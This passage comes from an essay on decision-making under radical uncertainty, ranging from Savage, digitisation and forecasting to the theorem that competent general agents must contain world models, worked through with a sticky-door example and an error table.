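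That reply is correct, but it leaves more room for Friston's view than it seems to. By Savage's theorem, if her comparisons are consistent and detailed enough, Friston could still describe her *as if* she had probabilities. The dispute would then be about what happens in her head. Digitisation provides some evidence on that question, but it is limited. It shows people failing to average in small, well-defined problems, and Johnson and colleagues say that their theory explains little about problems where the probabilities are known.

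They see a promising compromise in the idea that people have no explicit probabilities but sample from their beliefs. If each person imagined just one explanation for the fall in sales, 70 per cent would forecast 100 and 30 per cent would forecast 60. If people digitise, almost everyone should forecast 100. An experimenter could tell the two apart from the distribution of individual forecasts.

The economist Mervyn King asked whether a general theory of decisions under radical uncertainty is possible. Johnson and colleagues answer that their theory explains how people decide but probably cannot predict or prescribe their choices. They have no detailed account of where new narratives come from, though they attribute much of this to families, history and culture. This is plausible, but it moves the problem of framing from one person to many. They admit that a story can spread because it marks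 people as members of a group, whether or not it helps anyone make good decisions.

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein applies the distinction between small and large worlds to international politics. In *Protean Power* (2018), he and Lucia Seybert distinguish the power to control others, which works when actors can calculate risks, from the power that arises when people improvise under uncertainty. The fall of the Berlin Wall illustrates the difference. On 9 November 1989 an East German spokesman mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied immediately. Crowds gathered at the crossings, and the guards, who had no orders for this situation, eventually opened the gates.

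No analyst's table included that press conference. But improvisation is easy to find after a surprise, and a theory used only to label surprises afterwards cannot be wrong. Forecasting is a harder test. In a tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political events, and the best were accurate year after year. Probabilities are therefore somewhat useful in international politics. However, the organisers had written questions with clear answers and deadlines, so they had already turned parts of a large world into small ones.

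### What a competent agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain enough information to predict what its actions will do. Under those conditions, a robot cannot become very capable without a model of its surroundings, although Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model suggests that it might.

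Their agent takes a goal and chooses actions. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps that the agent must complete in order. Let P be the true chance that an action leads from one state to another. Then an observer who knows only how the agent responds to goals can estimate P with an error of at most

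√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent faces choices that amount to bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. Its goal is to either press a green button and then have the door open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open on more than k. The chance of six or fewer openings is 35 per cent, and of seven or fewer, 62 per cent. The best robot therefore presses red when k is 6 and green when k is 7. An observer who finds where the robot switches learns that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time.

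Each push counts as two steps (reaching the door and getting the required result), and pressing the button counts as one more. The table gives the largest possible error for this door.

| Pushes | Depth of goal | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best one must have an accurate model if it can achieve very long goals. In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the models' error shrank as agents learned to achieve longer goals. They also recovered accurate models from agents that often fell short of the theorem's standard of competence.

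Savage also derived probabilities from choices between bets, but he assumed that the person's choices were consistent, so his probabilities were only the person's own beliefs and could be badly wrong. Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent succeeds, so the probabilities they recover must be close to the true ones. This assumption is also the theorem's weakness. The robot cannot make the door open more often, so it can do well at these goals only by betting well on the door, and it is not very surprising that a robot that bets well must know something about the door.

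The theorem doesn't apply to Herbert, which had only one task. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a useful model from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results. If a robot pushes a door instead of pulling it, an observer learns that pushing works better, but not how often either works. These results therefore don't count against Brooks's approach for simple agents. The first Roomba vacuum cleaner, sold in 2002 by iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, didn't use a map of the home, but later models, which an owner can send to a particular room, do.

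A model of this kind is also more relational than the word "model" suggests. It records what will happen if a particular agent acts in a certain way, which is close to what Gibson meant by an affordance. The theorem doesn't require the agent to store the model separately or consult it before acting, so an agent could satisfy the theorem even if its internal structure looked more like a set of skills than a map.

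Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent can observe the whole state of its world and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and showed that agents competent at a smaller range of goals must also contain a model. For agents that choose at random, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because a robot that knows nothing about the door can still do at least half as well as the best robot. If it tosses a coin to choose its button, it will succeed half the time, whatever the door is like, and the best robot can succeed at most every time.

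Both results still require a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that never change. These are the conditions of a small world, so the theorems do not refute Jaeger and colleagues, who are concerned with worlds that nobody can describe this way. Even when the conditions hold, the model can omit rare events. Suppose the door jams once in a thousand pushes, but the robot can free it. The permitted error at a depth of 201 is about 0.003, three times the true probability, so a robot could be nearly perfect at goals of that depth and still act as if the door never jams. If the door jammed permanently, the robot could not return to the other states, and the theorem would not apply.
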